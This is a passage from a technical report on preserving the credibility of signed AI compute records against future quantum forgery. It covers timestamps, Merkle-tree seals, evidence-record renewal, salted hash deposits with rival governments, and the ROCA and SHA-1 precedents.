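Government purchasing could still affect other buyers indirectly, because designing an advanced chip is so expensive that makers prefer to sell the same one to all customers. If the Pentagon and large cloud companies insist on ML-DSA, everyone else will probably get it too. But a company that preferred deniable records could leave ML-DSA switched off, so an AI agreement would have to require post-quantum signatures explicitly and set its own deadline.

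### Mosca's inequality for a chip bought in 2027

Mosca's inequality gives a rough test of whether such a date is early enough. Some records are at risk if the years they must remain credible (X) plus the years until the last classical signature (Y) exceed the years until the break date (Z).

Suppose a company buys a GPU at the start of 2027 and uses it for six years. The GPU can sign only with P-384, and each record must remain credible for ten years after the GPU signs it. X is 10 and Y is 6, so the classical signature has to remain secure for 16 years, until the start of 2043. Of the four illustrative dates worked out earlier for a machine that could break P-384 (2033, 2037, 2039 and 2048), only 2048 is late enough.

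The inequality shows whether any records will be at risk, but not how many. If the GPU makes records at a steady rate, a break at the start of 2040 would affect the half signed since the start of 2030, and a break at the start of 2037 would affect them all.

Cryptographers disagree about the value of X for signatures. Bart Preneel uses a similar sum in a talk from June 2026 (Preneel (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*). In his example for encrypted data, the quantum computer arrives in 14 years, the migration takes four and the data must stay secret for ten, so the migration has to start now. For digital signatures, he sets the last number, X, to about zero. D'Onghia and Lioy argue that signatures need long-term security because attackers can collect them now and attack them later.

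Preneel's figure is right for a signature that someone checks immediately and never needs again. With X at zero, the GPU is safe if the break date comes after the start of 2033. Keeping its records as evidence moves the earliest safe break date to 2043, so a buyer who used the ordinary rule for signatures would set it ten years too early.

Y may also be longer than the life of one GPU, because a company can't buy a post-quantum chip until someone sells one. If a manufacturer starts designing one in 2027 and takes three years to bring it to market, customers may keep buying classical chips until 2030.

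| Last classical chip bought (start of year) | Last classical signature | Its records must stand until |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2033 | 2043 |
| 2030 | 2036 | 2046 |
| 2032 | 2038 | 2048 |

Meeting the federal deadlines would not be enough for records that must stay credible for ten years. If a high-impact system used ECDSA until the end of 2031, its last records signed that way would have to stay credible until the end of 2041. For a lower-priority system that switched at the end of 2035, the date would be the end of 2045. An agreement that depends on old records therefore needs an earlier deadline or some other protection.

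A firmware update could reduce Y. If the GPU got a properly certified ML-DSA key at the start of 2029, its last classically signed records would have to remain credible only until 2039. Such an update depends on the manufacturer and on whether the chip can keep a new key safe.

The archive can reduce X to almost nothing by sealing each record on the day it arrives, without waiting for either. A break in 2034 would then come too late to affect any of the GPU's records, if people in 2043 still trust the seals. Sealing is the more practical option for chips already in data centres, and probably for most of those sold in 2027.

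## Timestamping and renewing records before a break

Sealing can protect a classically signed record only if later readers can tell when the archive sealed it. The archive therefore needs a timestamp that outlasts the signature it protects.

### What a timestamp proves

Suppose the company gets a timestamp dated 3 April 2027 for its March 2027 record. If the timestamp is genuine, nobody can have forged the record with a quantum computer built in 2037. The timestamp gives only the latest date the record could have been made. The record shows the earliest date only if it contains something unpredictable, such as an inspector's nonce or a random number that a public service released on that date.

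A timestamp shows that the device's signature already existed on a date when nobody could forge it. The signature identifies the record's author, which a timestamp can't do because anyone can timestamp anyone else's file. A timestamp also doesn't show that the record is true. If the counting program reported 8×10^24 operations for a run that used 2×10^25, the timestamp preserves the false total.

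The timestamp must therefore cover the signature as well as the text. Otherwise the company could write two versions in 2027, each with a different total, and timestamp both before either was signed. In 2038 it could pick the more convenient version and add a forged P-384 signature.

Timestamps also can't be used to detect missing records. If a company timestamps only nine of its ten training runs, those nine timestamps are valid but give no sign that a tenth run took place.

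### Signed timestamps

Most timestamps come from a service that signs them. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the usual procedure, known as RFC 3161:

1. The company hashes the signed record and sends the hash to the time service.
2. The service adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
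3. The company checks the signed result, called a token, and stores it with the record.
4. A later reader hashes the record again, compares the hash with the one in the token, and checks the service's signature.

The service never sees the record, and the standard forbids it to examine the hash beyond checking that the length fits the algorithm.

A timestamp token signed with RSA or an elliptic curve is as vulnerable as the record. A forger in 2038 who has recovered the device's key can also recover the time service's key and use it to issue a token dated April 2027.

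If someone steals a timestamping service's key, no token signed with that key can be trusted by itself, even if it is genuine. Adams and colleagues suggest two remedies, a log of every token the service has issued and a second token from another service. The log would also help against a quantum forger, provided outsiders have copies from before the break date. A second classical token would not help much, because the same quantum computer could break both services' keys.

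### Hashes that need no signature

Another way to date a record is to publish its hash where many people will keep copies. A SHA-384 hash is 96 hexadecimal characters, short enough to print in a newspaper. To backdate a record, a forger would have to replace the newspaper in every library or find a false record that matches the printed hash. No known quantum attack makes finding such a record feasible. According to *MoPS* (Weinert, Demirel and colleagues, 2017), this method requires a secure hash function, a publication that nobody can alter or delete, and witnesses who can confirm when the hash appeared.

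For an AI agreement, rival governments could be the witnesses. In April 2027 the company sends its record's hash to the American, Chinese and European authorities, and each enters it in a register with the date. If the Chinese government claims in 2038 that the company has only just written the record, its own register will show that it received the hash in April 2027. The government doesn't need to trust the company, a time service or any signature, because it kept the evidence itself.

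A government could still deny having received the hash, or lose its register. Each authority should therefore return a receipt with a post-quantum signature, and the authorities should exchange copies of their registers regularly. Anyone wanting to backdate a record would then need every government to alter its register.

### One timestamp for many records

An archive can cover many records with one timestamp by putting their hashes in a Merkle tree and timestamping only the root. XMSS also uses a Merkle tree, for its one-time keys.

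A toy version shows how this works. To combine a left-hand number a with a right-hand number b, compute 10a + 7b and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. (This rule is far too simple to be secure.) Suppose records A, B, C and D have the hashes 12, 45, 78 and 30:

- A and B: 10×12 + 7×45 = 435, which leaves 31
- C and D: 10×78 + 7×30 = 990, which leaves 81
- Root: 10×31 + 7×81 = 877, which leaves 69

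The archive timestamps the root, 69. To prove later that record C was in the tree, the company shows C and two numbers, 30 and 31, which make up its inclusion path. The reader hashes C to get 78, combines 78 with 30 to get 81, and combines 31 with 81 to get 69. If the company had altered C so that its hash was 77, the same steps would give 71 and then 100, which doesn't match the root.

The reader can check the proof without seeing A, B or D, even if the archive has deleted them. In a tree of a million records, each path has only 20 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-384.

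Kao compares two ways to protect old logs: signing every record again with a post-quantum key in a trusted environment, and protecting the root of each batch. For a batch of a million records, the second way needs one new signature instead of a million.

### Renewing the timestamp and renewing the hash

Post-quantum timestamps may also weaken one day. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, or RFC 4998 (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), defines a file format for archives that have to keep signed data for 30 years or more. An evidence record starts with one timestamp and, if the archive uses a tree, the inclusion path. The archive adds to the record in one of two ways, depending on which algorithm is weakening.

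If a timestamp's signature is at risk, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp on that hash, without having to open the records. An archive that has timestamped its records once a day for ten years could put all 3,650 old timestamps in a hash tree and renew them with one new timestamp.

If the hash function used in the tree is at risk, a new timestamp alone is not enough, because a forger might find a false record with the same old hash. The archive has to read every record again, use a stronger function to hash it together with all its earlier timestamps, and timestamp the new root. For compute records, the model weights have to be rehashed too. The March 2027 record contains only a hash of the weights, so rehashing the record alone would not stop someone from substituting other weights with the same old hash. If only the company has the weights, it has to take part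 in the renewal.

Both kinds of renewal have to happen before the old protection fails. Suppose a 2027 timestamp has a P-384 signature, the break date is in 2033, and the archive renews the timestamp in 2034. By then a forger could have made a false timestamp dated 2027 and had it renewed in the same way. The new timestamp proves only that the old one existed in 2034, after forgery had become possible.

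Gondrom and colleagues warn that an algorithm may turn out to have been insecure before this became public, so an archive may not know that it is renewing its records too late. They recommend keeping at least two evidence records, with different hash functions and with time services that use different signature algorithms. For compute records, one could use SHA-384 and ML-DSA while the other used SHA3-512 and SLH-DSA. Bouncy Castle, a widely used open-source library, already has functions for both kinds of renewal, documented in *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

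### What the security proofs assume

*On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems* (Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann, 2015) proves that a version of this method is secure. It compares the real archive with an ideal one that keeps a list of everything its time services have signed and rejects anything else. As long as the signature schemes are secure while in use, an attacker with limited computing power per unit of time has almost no chance of telling the two apart.

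The proof assumes that the archive acts as a notary. At each renewal, the archive checks the previous timestamp and vouches for it, so a later reader checks only the latest one. In the original standard, the reader checks the whole series. Geihs and colleagues point out that their proof requires more trust in the archive than the standard does. The extra trust seems easy to avoid for compute records, since a reader can check all the timestamps on a record renewed only two or three times.

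A more serious limitation of the 2015 model is that it keeps the attacker's computing power fixed. The same researchers removed this restriction a year later in *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection* (Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann, 2016). Their new model lets the attacker gain faster machines, new algorithms and eventually quantum computers, and obtain each time service's signing key once the key's period of use ends. The reader still checks every timestamp in the series.

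The chance of a successful forgery is then at most the sum of the chances of breaking each service during its own period of use, multiplied by a constant that limits the length of the series. One of their examples has 2^16 services, a constant of 2^8, and 128-bit security for each service. The archive as a whole loses 16 + 8 = 24 bits of security, leaving 104, which is still ample.

The 2016 proof applies only if time services give the correct time and archives replace every algorithm before anyone can break it. If someone secretly built a quantum computer, the second condition could fail without anyone else noticing.

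### Sealing classical signatures with post-quantum timestamps

In *A Post-Quantum Evidence Layer for Incremental Migration of Legacy Digital Signature Systems*, Dilly and Martina (2026) use evidence records for organisations that can't yet replace their classical signatures. Their method depends on an archive checking and sealing each signed document before an attacker can forge its RSA or elliptic-curve signature. Signers keep their existing keys, certificates and software.

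At sealing, the archive puts the following into a package:

- an identifier for the document
- the document's hash
- the classical signature
- the certificate chain
- information about whether any certificate has been revoked
- the result of the archive's own check of the signature
- the policy, or set of rules, that the archive applied

The archive hashes the package, adds the hash to a Merkle tree, and gets a token with a post-quantum signature on the root. The token has to come from an independent service that people trust to state the correct time. Dilly and Martina explain that a post-quantum signature by the archive itself would bind the archive to a date without giving anyone else a reason to believe that date.

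Someone who opens the document years later takes six steps:

1. Hash the package.
2. Use the inclusion path to compute the root.
3. Compare this root with the one in the evidence record.
4. Check that the token covers that root, then check its signature, its date, the service's policy and the service's certificates.
5. Check that the archive sealed the package before attackers could break the classical algorithm.
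6. Report the result that the archive recorded at sealing, together with its policy.

The last step relies on the archive's check before the break date, not on the signature still being valid. The package contains the signature and certificates, so a cautious reader with the document can repeat the check instead of accepting the archive's result.

| Situation | What the seal achieves | What it can't do |
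|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the document or package after sealing | The hashes no longer match the root | Detect the change if the hash function or the token's signature has failed |
| Someone breaks the classical algorithm after sealing | The sealed record stays protected | Stop new forgeries from appearing outside the archive |
| Someone forged the signature before sealing | It preserves what the archive saw | Reveal the forgery |
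| The archive checked the signature wrongly | It preserves the wrong result and the rules behind it | Correct the mistake |
| The token's algorithm is about to weaken | Renewal can extend the protection | Help if renewal comes too late |

#### Measurements

Dilly and Martina built part of this system by adapting PreserveEU, an open-source service for evidence records. They signed four PDF files ten times with each of seven algorithm settings. They sealed each of the 280 signed files separately on an ordinary computer with a six-core Intel processor.

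| Algorithm signing the token | Median time to make a token | Size of one evidence record |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with SHA-512 | 29 ms | 9.95 KiB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 3 ms | 23.00 KiB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 6 ms | 30.13 KiB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 6 ms | 39.49 KiB |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128F | 147 ms | 94.42 KiB |
| SLH-DSA-SHAKE-256F | 436.5 ms | 265.27 KiB |

The largest record is more than five times the size of a single SLH-DSA-256f signature, probably because it contains about four such signatures (one on the token and the rest on certificates) in a text format that makes them a third longer. Each further level of the Merkle tree added about 215 bytes, so a record from a tree with a million leaves would be only about 4 KiB larger.

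These time and storage requirements are small for an archive. Making one SLH-DSA-SHAKE-256F seal a day would take less than half a second of computing each day and produce about 1 GB in ten years. Checking an old RSA signature before sealing took a median of 91 or 96 ms, depending on the hash function, which was longer than making an ML-DSA token.

The prototype left out several parts that a compute archive would need. It hashed the signed file as received instead of building the full package, so it didn't seal the policy or the result of the archive's check. It made its tokens locally, without an independent clock, and did no renewals. Dilly and Martina tested classical signature checking only with RSA, while most AI hardware signs its reports with ECDSA. The measurements are good evidence that the overhead of post-quantum tokens is acceptable, but not that a complete archive works.

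### The March 2027 record, sealed and renewed

Suppose an archive seals the March 2027 record in January 2028. It first checks the record's P-384 signature and asks the manufacturer whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. The archive must store the manufacturer's signed answer and signed lists of expected firmware hashes with the record, because the online service may be gone by 2038. It then seals the record and these documents with a timestamp token signed with ML-DSA-87, and sends the root hash to three governments.

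Suppose researchers announce a better attack on lattices in 2034. ML-DSA-87 is still secure but may not be for long. The archive checks the 2028 token, hashes it, and gets a new token signed with SLH-DSA. It doesn't matter if somebody has broken P-384 in the meantime.

In 2038 the accuser claims that the company forged the record that year. An investigator checks the 2034 token, then the 2028 token it covers, and follows the inclusion path from the 2028 root to the package. The investigator then checks the record against the package and finds the total of 8×10^24 operations and the original signature.

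| Period | What had to stay secure |
|---|---|
| March 2027 to January 2028 | P-384 and the hash function |
| January 2028 to the 2034 renewal | ML-DSA-87 and the hash function |
| 2034 renewal to 2038 | SLH-DSA and the hash function |

By 2038 a forger with the P-384 key could sign a different record with a total of 2×10^25, but could not insert it into the 2028 tree. The accuser can still argue that the original record's total was false from the start.

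Sealing the record on arrival would have avoided ten months of risk. If the archive had missed the 2034 renewal and someone had broken ML-DSA in 2036, the 2028 token would have become worthless. The root in the three governments' registers would still have dated the record, which is a good reason to use both methods.

### Letting rivals hold hashes without reading the records

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies fear of spies and saboteurs as a likely reason for AI chip users to oppose verification. Depositing hashes instead of records avoids most of this problem because nobody can recover an unpredictable record from its hash.

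But some data is easy to guess. Suppose the company deposits the hash of a short statement that gives only the run's total, to three significant digits. There are 2,700 such numbers between 10^23 and 10^26, so a rival government could hash the statement with each one in a fraction of a second and see which hash matches. A full record is harder to guess because it includes a signature and a nonce, but the company may want to make each field a separate leaf of a Merkle tree so that it can reveal the total without revealing the dates. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses Merkle trees in this way to let a verifier check selected values from an AI model's computation. But the inclusion path for the total may contain the hash of the end date, and anyone who sees that hash could find the date by hashing every day of the year.

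The solution is to add a salt, a secret random number, to each item before hashing it. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), each file gets its own 32-byte salt, and the published value is a hash of a fixed tag, the salt and the file's hash. A rival testing a guess about a file would also have to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values. When the company reveals the file and the salt, anyone can check them against the published value. The company can't switch to a different file by choosing another salt, because that would require finding a hash collision.

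A company that regretted its record could claim to have lost the salt or the file. The agreement would have to either require a backup or count it as a violation if the company can't open its deposit. The backup could be an encrypted copy that a government holds while the company keeps the key. Gondrom and colleagues warn that a timestamp on encrypted data may not prove what the original data was, since someone might find another key that decrypts it to something else. The company could prevent this by also depositing a salted hash of the original record.

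### Exposing missing records

Numbering records in sequence can discourage a company from hiding a bad one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* provides for numbered streams of deposits, and each server that receives a deposit returns a signed receipt. If a government has records 41 and 43, it can demand record 42. If the company gives two governments different records numbered 42, the governments can find out by comparing their registers.

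The company can also include in each record the hash of the previous record. Kao's audit records have a field for this. If the company removes record 42, record 43 still contains record 42's hash, and no remaining record matches it. The company could rebuild the chain from record 43 onward, but, as with AMORT-V1's checkpoints, the new chain would conflict with any copies of the old one outsiders held.

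*Training Witnesses* (2026) applies the same idea within a training run. For each step, the developer commits to the training data, the model's parameters and the optimizer state, which contains the values the training algorithm carries from one step to the next. The state at the end of each step must match the state at the start of the next, so cutting a thousand steps to lower the operation count would leave a visible gap.

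None of this reveals a run that the company never recorded. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate task in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which involves finding both undeclared uses of known computing clusters and clusters that nobody has declared. Numbered reports covering every hour of every GPU would help find the undeclared uses but not the undeclared clusters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests also matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. This could expose an unrecorded run if the company released the model, but not if it used the model only internally.

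### Whom each method requires people to trust

With a single time service, everyone has to trust one organisation to give the correct time and protect its key. *LoT* (Vigil, Demirel and colleagues) warns that such a service may not deserve full trust and proposes using reputation to judge it. A service in a country that is a party to the dispute would be a particularly poor choice.

Using several services reduces dependence on any one of them. If the rules require tokens from at least three of five named services, a forger needs three to cooperate, and a genuine record can still qualify if two are offline or refuse to help. The services should be in rival countries and use different algorithms. Otherwise, one government or one mathematical discovery could compromise them all.

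A public append-only log is a Merkle tree that anyone can inspect and that the operator may only add to. Suppose a log contains the four records from the toy example, and the operator adds four more whose combined hash is 20. The new root is 10×69 + 7×20 = 830, which leaves a remainder of 22. Anyone who kept the old root, 69, can combine it with 20 and check that the result matches the new root, which confirms that the first four records have not changed. Web browsers already rely on logs like this to expose improperly issued website certificates.

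A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people. Outsiders can detect this by comparing the roots they received. If the operator signs the roots with a classical scheme, someone with a quantum computer could later forge the operator's signature on a conflicting root and blame the operator. Outsiders therefore need to keep their own dated copies of the roots.

Blockchains spread the copies more widely. An archive can put a Merkle root in a Bitcoin transaction, and rewriting the block that contains it would mean redoing the computing work for every later block. That work is hashing, which Shor's algorithm does not speed up. The parties who approve Ethereum's blocks, however, sign them with elliptic-curve keys. After the break date, an attacker could recover those keys and sign a false history, and people would need saved copies of the real one to reject it.

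Dilly and Martina point out that blockchain evidence depends on the network staying available and its participants continuing to agree, and that public blockchains add fees and delays. For a compute agreement, Bitcoin seems useful for keeping an extra copy, but governments may not want their evidence to depend on it.

| Method | Whom or what one must trust | Effect of breaking classical signatures |
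|---|---|---|
| One time service | That service | A forger can backdate its classical tokens |
| Three of five time services | That no three of them would cheat together | The same, if at least three use classical signatures |
| Hashes held by rival governments | That at least one government kept an honest register | None |
| Public append-only log | The operator, or outsiders who kept its roots | Saved roots still work, but classically signed roots alone do not |
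| Bitcoin | That no group controls most of the mining, and that copies survive | No direct effect on old blocks |

All these methods can date a hash without anyone reading the record. Weinert and colleagues contrast them with a notary, who checks the contents before signing. The notary can catch a bad signature at once, but may see sensitive data. In a compute agreement, an inspector could check the full record at the company's office while rival governments received only its salted hash.

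### Post-quantum time services at the end of 2026

Software for post-quantum timestamps is easier to find than a working public service. Entrust's *Timestamping Authority integration report* lists ML-DSA among the algorithms its product can use to sign timestamps. Ascertia's *Implementing PKI & Digital Signatures using PQC in ADSS Server* describes adding post-quantum algorithms to existing formats, including RFC 3161. Both companies sell software that other organisations can use to run a timestamping service.

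In Vietnam, the July 2026 profile of Mobile-ID's *Trusted PQC TSA & Long-Term Evidence* (2026) lists the product as a "controlled pilot". One small public service is already running as a free beta. Its operator, sasasavic, says in *Free Quantum-Resistant Timestamping API (Dual-Signature and Bitcoin)* that the service signs each hash with both ECDSA P-256 and ML-DSA-65 and records the hash in Bitcoin. It is a welcome experiment, but a treaty archive would need a more established operator.

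Established providers still offer timestamp tokens signed with classical algorithms. Namirial, a European provider, scheduled tests for February 2026 of a new timestamp authority with an option to use ECDSA, a classical algorithm. Dilly and Martina made their own tokens because they could not find a post-quantum service with the features they needed.

An archive could start now by getting a classical timestamp token and depositing the same Merkle root with several governments, then add a post-quantum token when a suitable service opens. If the break came before that token was added, the classical token would lose its value as evidence, but the governments' registers would still show that the root existed by the date of deposit.

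## Whether a record timestamped before a break should still be believed

In 2038, anyone who relies on the sealed March 2027 record needs a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on P-384 still being secure. The argument for belief has five premises:

1. An archive sealed the record in January 2028.
2. Nobody could forge a P-384 signature at that time.
3. The archive checked the signature and certificates correctly.
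4. None of the signing keys in the chain had leaked by then.
5. The seal has held ever since.

If all five are true, the counting program signed a total of 8×10^24 operations no later than January 2028. Whether the program counted correctly is as uncertain as it was in 2027.

### Why the date of the seal is enough

The premises about forgery and leaks describe January 2028, ten months after the program signed the record. Mets and Parsovs (2019) explain in *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme* that this is usually good enough because some properties can change only from good to bad. A broken algorithm never becomes secure again, so an algorithm that was secure at sealing was also secure at signing. The same is true of keys, because a leaked key can't become secret again.

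Certificates are an exception if the issuer can suspend them. Suppose a manufacturer suspends a GPU's certificate from June to September 2027 while it investigates a possible theft, then restores it. A record signed in July and sealed in October would pass the archive's check, although the certificate was suspended when the device signed. Mets and Parsovs found this gap in Estonian law, under which a signature made during a suspension is invalid even though the timestamp can't show that it was made then. Makers of AI chips could close the gap by publishing a dated list of suspensions, or by replacing suspension with permanent revocation.

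### Objections about the date, the keys and the seal

The date is only as reliable as whoever recorded it. A time service might have had a faulty clock or taken a bribe, so hashes held by rival governments are better evidence than a single token. An accuser could also make the record look newer than it is. Anyone who holds a signed document can usually get another timestamp for it, so the accuser could remove the 2028 timestamp from a copy, get a new one in 2036, and present the record as dating from that year. An investigator should therefore look for the earliest timestamp. Mets and Parsovs note that the EU's officially recognised providers must keep records of the timestamps they issue.

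The archive may have checked the signature incorrectly, perhaps because its software ignored one of the certificates. An investigator can repeat the check if the archive kept everything it used. Otherwise, the investigator has to trust the archive about whatever is missing, such as the manufacturer's answer about revoked certificates.

A leaked key is harder to rule out. Estonia issued identity cards whose chips were supposed to generate their own signing keys, but for about 12,500 of them somebody generated the keys outside the chip. Whoever did so could sign without the card or its PIN, according to id.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. A researcher noticed because the first byte of a public key made on the chip should lie between 144 and 167, and on these cards it did not, according to a slide in CRoCS's *Analysis and use of RSA keypair generation bias* (2020).

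A timestamp can't help with such a key, because the leak came before the first signature. The Estonian authorities knew of no misuse and treated the existing signatures as valid. That is weak reassurance, since a signature made with a copied key looks like any other. But the same objection applied in 2027, so it isn't a new reason to reject the record in 2038. Sealing also protects the record from any later leak.

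If the archive missed a renewal and the seal failed, the investigator would have to rely on the governments' registers.

### A secret break before the seal

The hardest objection is that somebody may have secretly been able to forge P-384 signatures before January 2028. The break would then predate the seal, so the archive might have sealed a forgery, and nothing in the record could show whether this had happened.

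Something similar happened with a flaw in RSA keys. In late January 2017, researchers in the Czech Republic, Britain and Italy found that they could compute the private keys made by widely used security chips from the German company Infineon. They told Infineon on 1 February and the public on 16 October, according to *Public disclosure* by CRoCS, the Czech laboratory involved. For eight and a half months, a small group could have forged signatures that almost everyone else trusted. The flaw had existed since at least 2012, and nobody can prove that no one else found it during those years.

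Early sealing is the best defence against this objection, because the secret break has to come before the seal, not just before 2038. A secret machine ready by January 2028 would have to be far ahead of anything public. This defence is much weaker for a record sealed in 2033, the earliest of the four illustrative dates for a machine that could break P-384.

The forger would also have needed a reason to act before January 2028. A rival government in 2027 would not have known what people would be arguing about in 2038. But the company would have known immediately if it had exceeded the limit, and it would have had ten months to find someone with a secret quantum computer and forge a clean record. Sealing the record on the day it was signed would have left the company almost no time to do this.

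The possibility of a secret method that runs on ordinary computers, perhaps found with the help of AI, also deserves some weight, because such a method would not need special hardware.

The signature scheme may have been secretly broken before the record was sealed. A useful response to this objection is to estimate how likely such a break was by the sealing date and reduce the weight of the record accordingly. The objection would also undermine every other signature anyone has ever relied on, which makes it inconvenient but doesn't refute it.

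### How much a valid signature is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. A record is false here if the counting program never signed it. A genuine record almost certainly has a valid signature, so the ratio is about 1 divided by the probability that a false record would have one too. An investigator multiplies this ratio by the odds they gave the record of being genuine before they saw the signature.

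| Probability of a valid signature on a false record | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the record is genuine, starting from even odds | Starting from odds of 10 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0.02, with a sound early seal | 50 | 98% | 83% |
| 0.2, once forgery has become possible | 5 | 83% | 33% |

These probabilities are only illustrative. The 0.2 might be a 50% chance that a suitable quantum computer exists by 2038, multiplied by a 40% chance that a company with a false record could get access to it. The 0.02 might be the sum of 1% for a stolen key, 0.5% for a secret early break and 0.5% for a mistaken or corrupt seal.

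A ratio of a million was probably never realistic, because it would hold only if breaking the mathematics were the only way to cheat. A 1% chance of a stolen key would limit the ratio to 100 even in 2027. On these numbers, the quantum computer reduces the ratio for an unsealed signature from about 100 to 5, while an early seal keeps it at 50.

Even a ratio of 5 is useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose the investigator starts at 10 to 1 against the record and also finds electricity bills that are four times as likely if the record is genuine as if it is forged. Multiplying the two ratios gives 20, so the odds become 2 to 1 in favour, or 67%. This multiplication works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A second copy of the same signed file adds almost nothing, because a forger could have copied the file too.

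### Five records compared

The next table applies the same method to five versions of the March 2027 record. In the versions that have a seal, the seal has a post-quantum signature.

| Record | What it can establish in 2038 | Main remaining doubt | Illustrative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-384, sealed by outsiders in January 2028 | The signature existed when forgery was very unlikely | A stolen key, or a secret break before 2028 | 50 |
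| P-384, sealed by outsiders in January 2033, a year before the first public break | The signature existed by January 2033 | A secret break before 2033 | 10 |
| P-384, never sealed | Someone who had stolen, computed or legitimately held the key signed it at some point | Forgery at any time up to 2038 | 5 |
| P-384, sealed only by the company's own service | The company vouched for the record at some point | The company could have backdated the seal | 5 if the company relies on it, about 50 if its opponent does |
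| ML-DSA-87 from the start, never sealed | Someone with the device's key signed it at some point | A stolen key or an attack on lattices at any time up to 2038 | About 12 |

The ratio for the 2033 seal includes an extra 8% for the possibility of a secret break. A secret quantum computer is most plausible in the years just before a public break, so a seal made then may be less reliable than it looks.

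How much the company's own seal is worth depends on who presents the record. If the company presents it as proof of innocence, the seal adds nothing, because the company holds the sealing key and can choose any date. If a former employee publishes a sealed record showing 2×10^25 operations, the company will find it hard to disown, because a rival government with a quantum computer could forge the P-384 signature but not the company's post-quantum seal. A timestamping service run by the company is worth having for evidence against the company, but it can't replace an independent one.

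The ML-DSA-87 record avoids the quantum threat but has no reliable date. In NIST's *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, Barker (2009) explains that a signing time written into a message gives no assurance unless people have reason to trust it. NIST (2025) has since withdrawn the document in favour of newer timestamping standards from other bodies. Without a seal, a thief who copied the device's key in 2035 could sign a record dated 2027. The ratio of 12 comes from the earlier illustrative 3% chance of an attack on ML-DSA plus a 5% chance that the key is stolen at some point in eleven years. Sealing the ML-DSA record on arrival would remove most of both doubts.

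### What happened after the Infineon flaw

The Infineon flaw, known as ROCA, is the closest precedent so far for a quantum break, because the attacker needed only the public key. To save time, the chips built their RSA primes from a formula instead of choosing them freely. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that every prime had the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

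where M is the product of the first several primes (2 × 3 × 5 and so on, up to 701 for a 2048-bit key) and only k and a are secret.

If M were only 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), a large prime could leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M. But 65537 leaves a remainder of 17, and the powers of 17 leave only 12 different remainders, so the formula could produce only a quarter of the possible primes. With the real M, the formula excludes nearly all possible primes, and an attacker can search the rest. In 2017, recovering a 2048-bit key on rented computers cost at most about $40,000, and half that on average.

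The flaw also affected attestation keys. Nemec and colleagues found it in the TPMs of ten of the 41 laptop models they tested, and warned that anyone who recovered a TPM's attestation key could forge attestation reports. Quantum computers pose the same threat to compute records.

Estonia had the most signatures at stake, because its citizens use their identity cards to sign contracts. About 800,000 cards had the flaw, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). The government suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, and owners renewed 494,000, the authority reported in *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*. The renewed cards used P-384, because the chips and most software already supported it. Their new signatures will therefore need protection from quantum computers.

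Signatures made before the suspension remained valid. The Estonian company Cybernetica, which analysed possible solutions, explains that legally binding signatures in Estonia had always had timestamps, so people could prove they had signed before the flaw became public. The timestamps could not rule out that someone already knew of the flaw when they signed. Affected cards had been in use for up to three years, and The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017) reported in September that signing with them was still safe. In effect, Estonia assumed that nobody had secretly exploited the flaw.

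That was a reasonable assumption for ordinary contracts. Recovering the keys of all 760,000 cards would have cost about $15 billion, or about $20,000 per card, and few contracts would have repaid that. But a company or government might pay far more to forge one disputed compute record.

An archive also should not expect a prompt warning. Estonia's review found that the country learned of the flaw from the researchers, and that neither the manufacturers nor the international notification system had alerted it. IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reported that former Estonian president Toomas Hendrik Ilves complained that Infineon had known since February.

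Anyone could test a public key for the ROCA flaw in microseconds, so a court could tell which signatures were in doubt. A quantum break would put every P-384 key in doubt, and a court could then tell safe signatures from unsafe ones only by their dates.

### What happened after SHA-1

The hash function SHA-1 has taken much longer to retire. According to NIST, researchers announced a serious attack on its collision resistance in 2005. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures and timestamps as soon as practical, and to use its successors after 2010. NIST's later policies, collected in *Hash Functions*, explicitly allowed agencies to keep verifying old SHA-1 signatures and timestamps. NIST plans to end SHA-1's remaining uses for protecting data by the end of 2030, but will keep the specification available for handling older material.

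Continuing to accept old signatures was safer with SHA-1 than it would be with P-384. The known attacks on SHA-1 only find collisions, so an old signature is suspect mainly if someone prepared two versions of the document before the signing. A quantum computer that could break P-384 would let a forger sign any text and backdate it.

Estonia took a stricter approach with an old file format that depended on SHA-1. From July 2021, its official software labelled signatures in that format "valid (with a warning)". The label did not apply to documents that had received a new timestamp before 1 July 2018, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The new version of the ID card software will change the status* (2021). An AI agreement might adopt a similar cut-off date, but such a date can come late. Estonia's fell 16 months after researchers published the first actual SHA-1 collision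 in February 2017.

### What courts and tribunals would do

A court would ask who has to prove what, rather than calculate a likelihood ratio. The answer depends on where the parties bring the dispute.

Article 41 of the European Union's eIDAS regulation requires courts to presume that a "qualified" timestamp shows the correct date and time and that nobody has altered the data since, though the other side can try to prove otherwise. Qualified timestamps come from providers that national authorities supervise. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or not qualified, so a hash in a government register would be admissible, but without the presumption.

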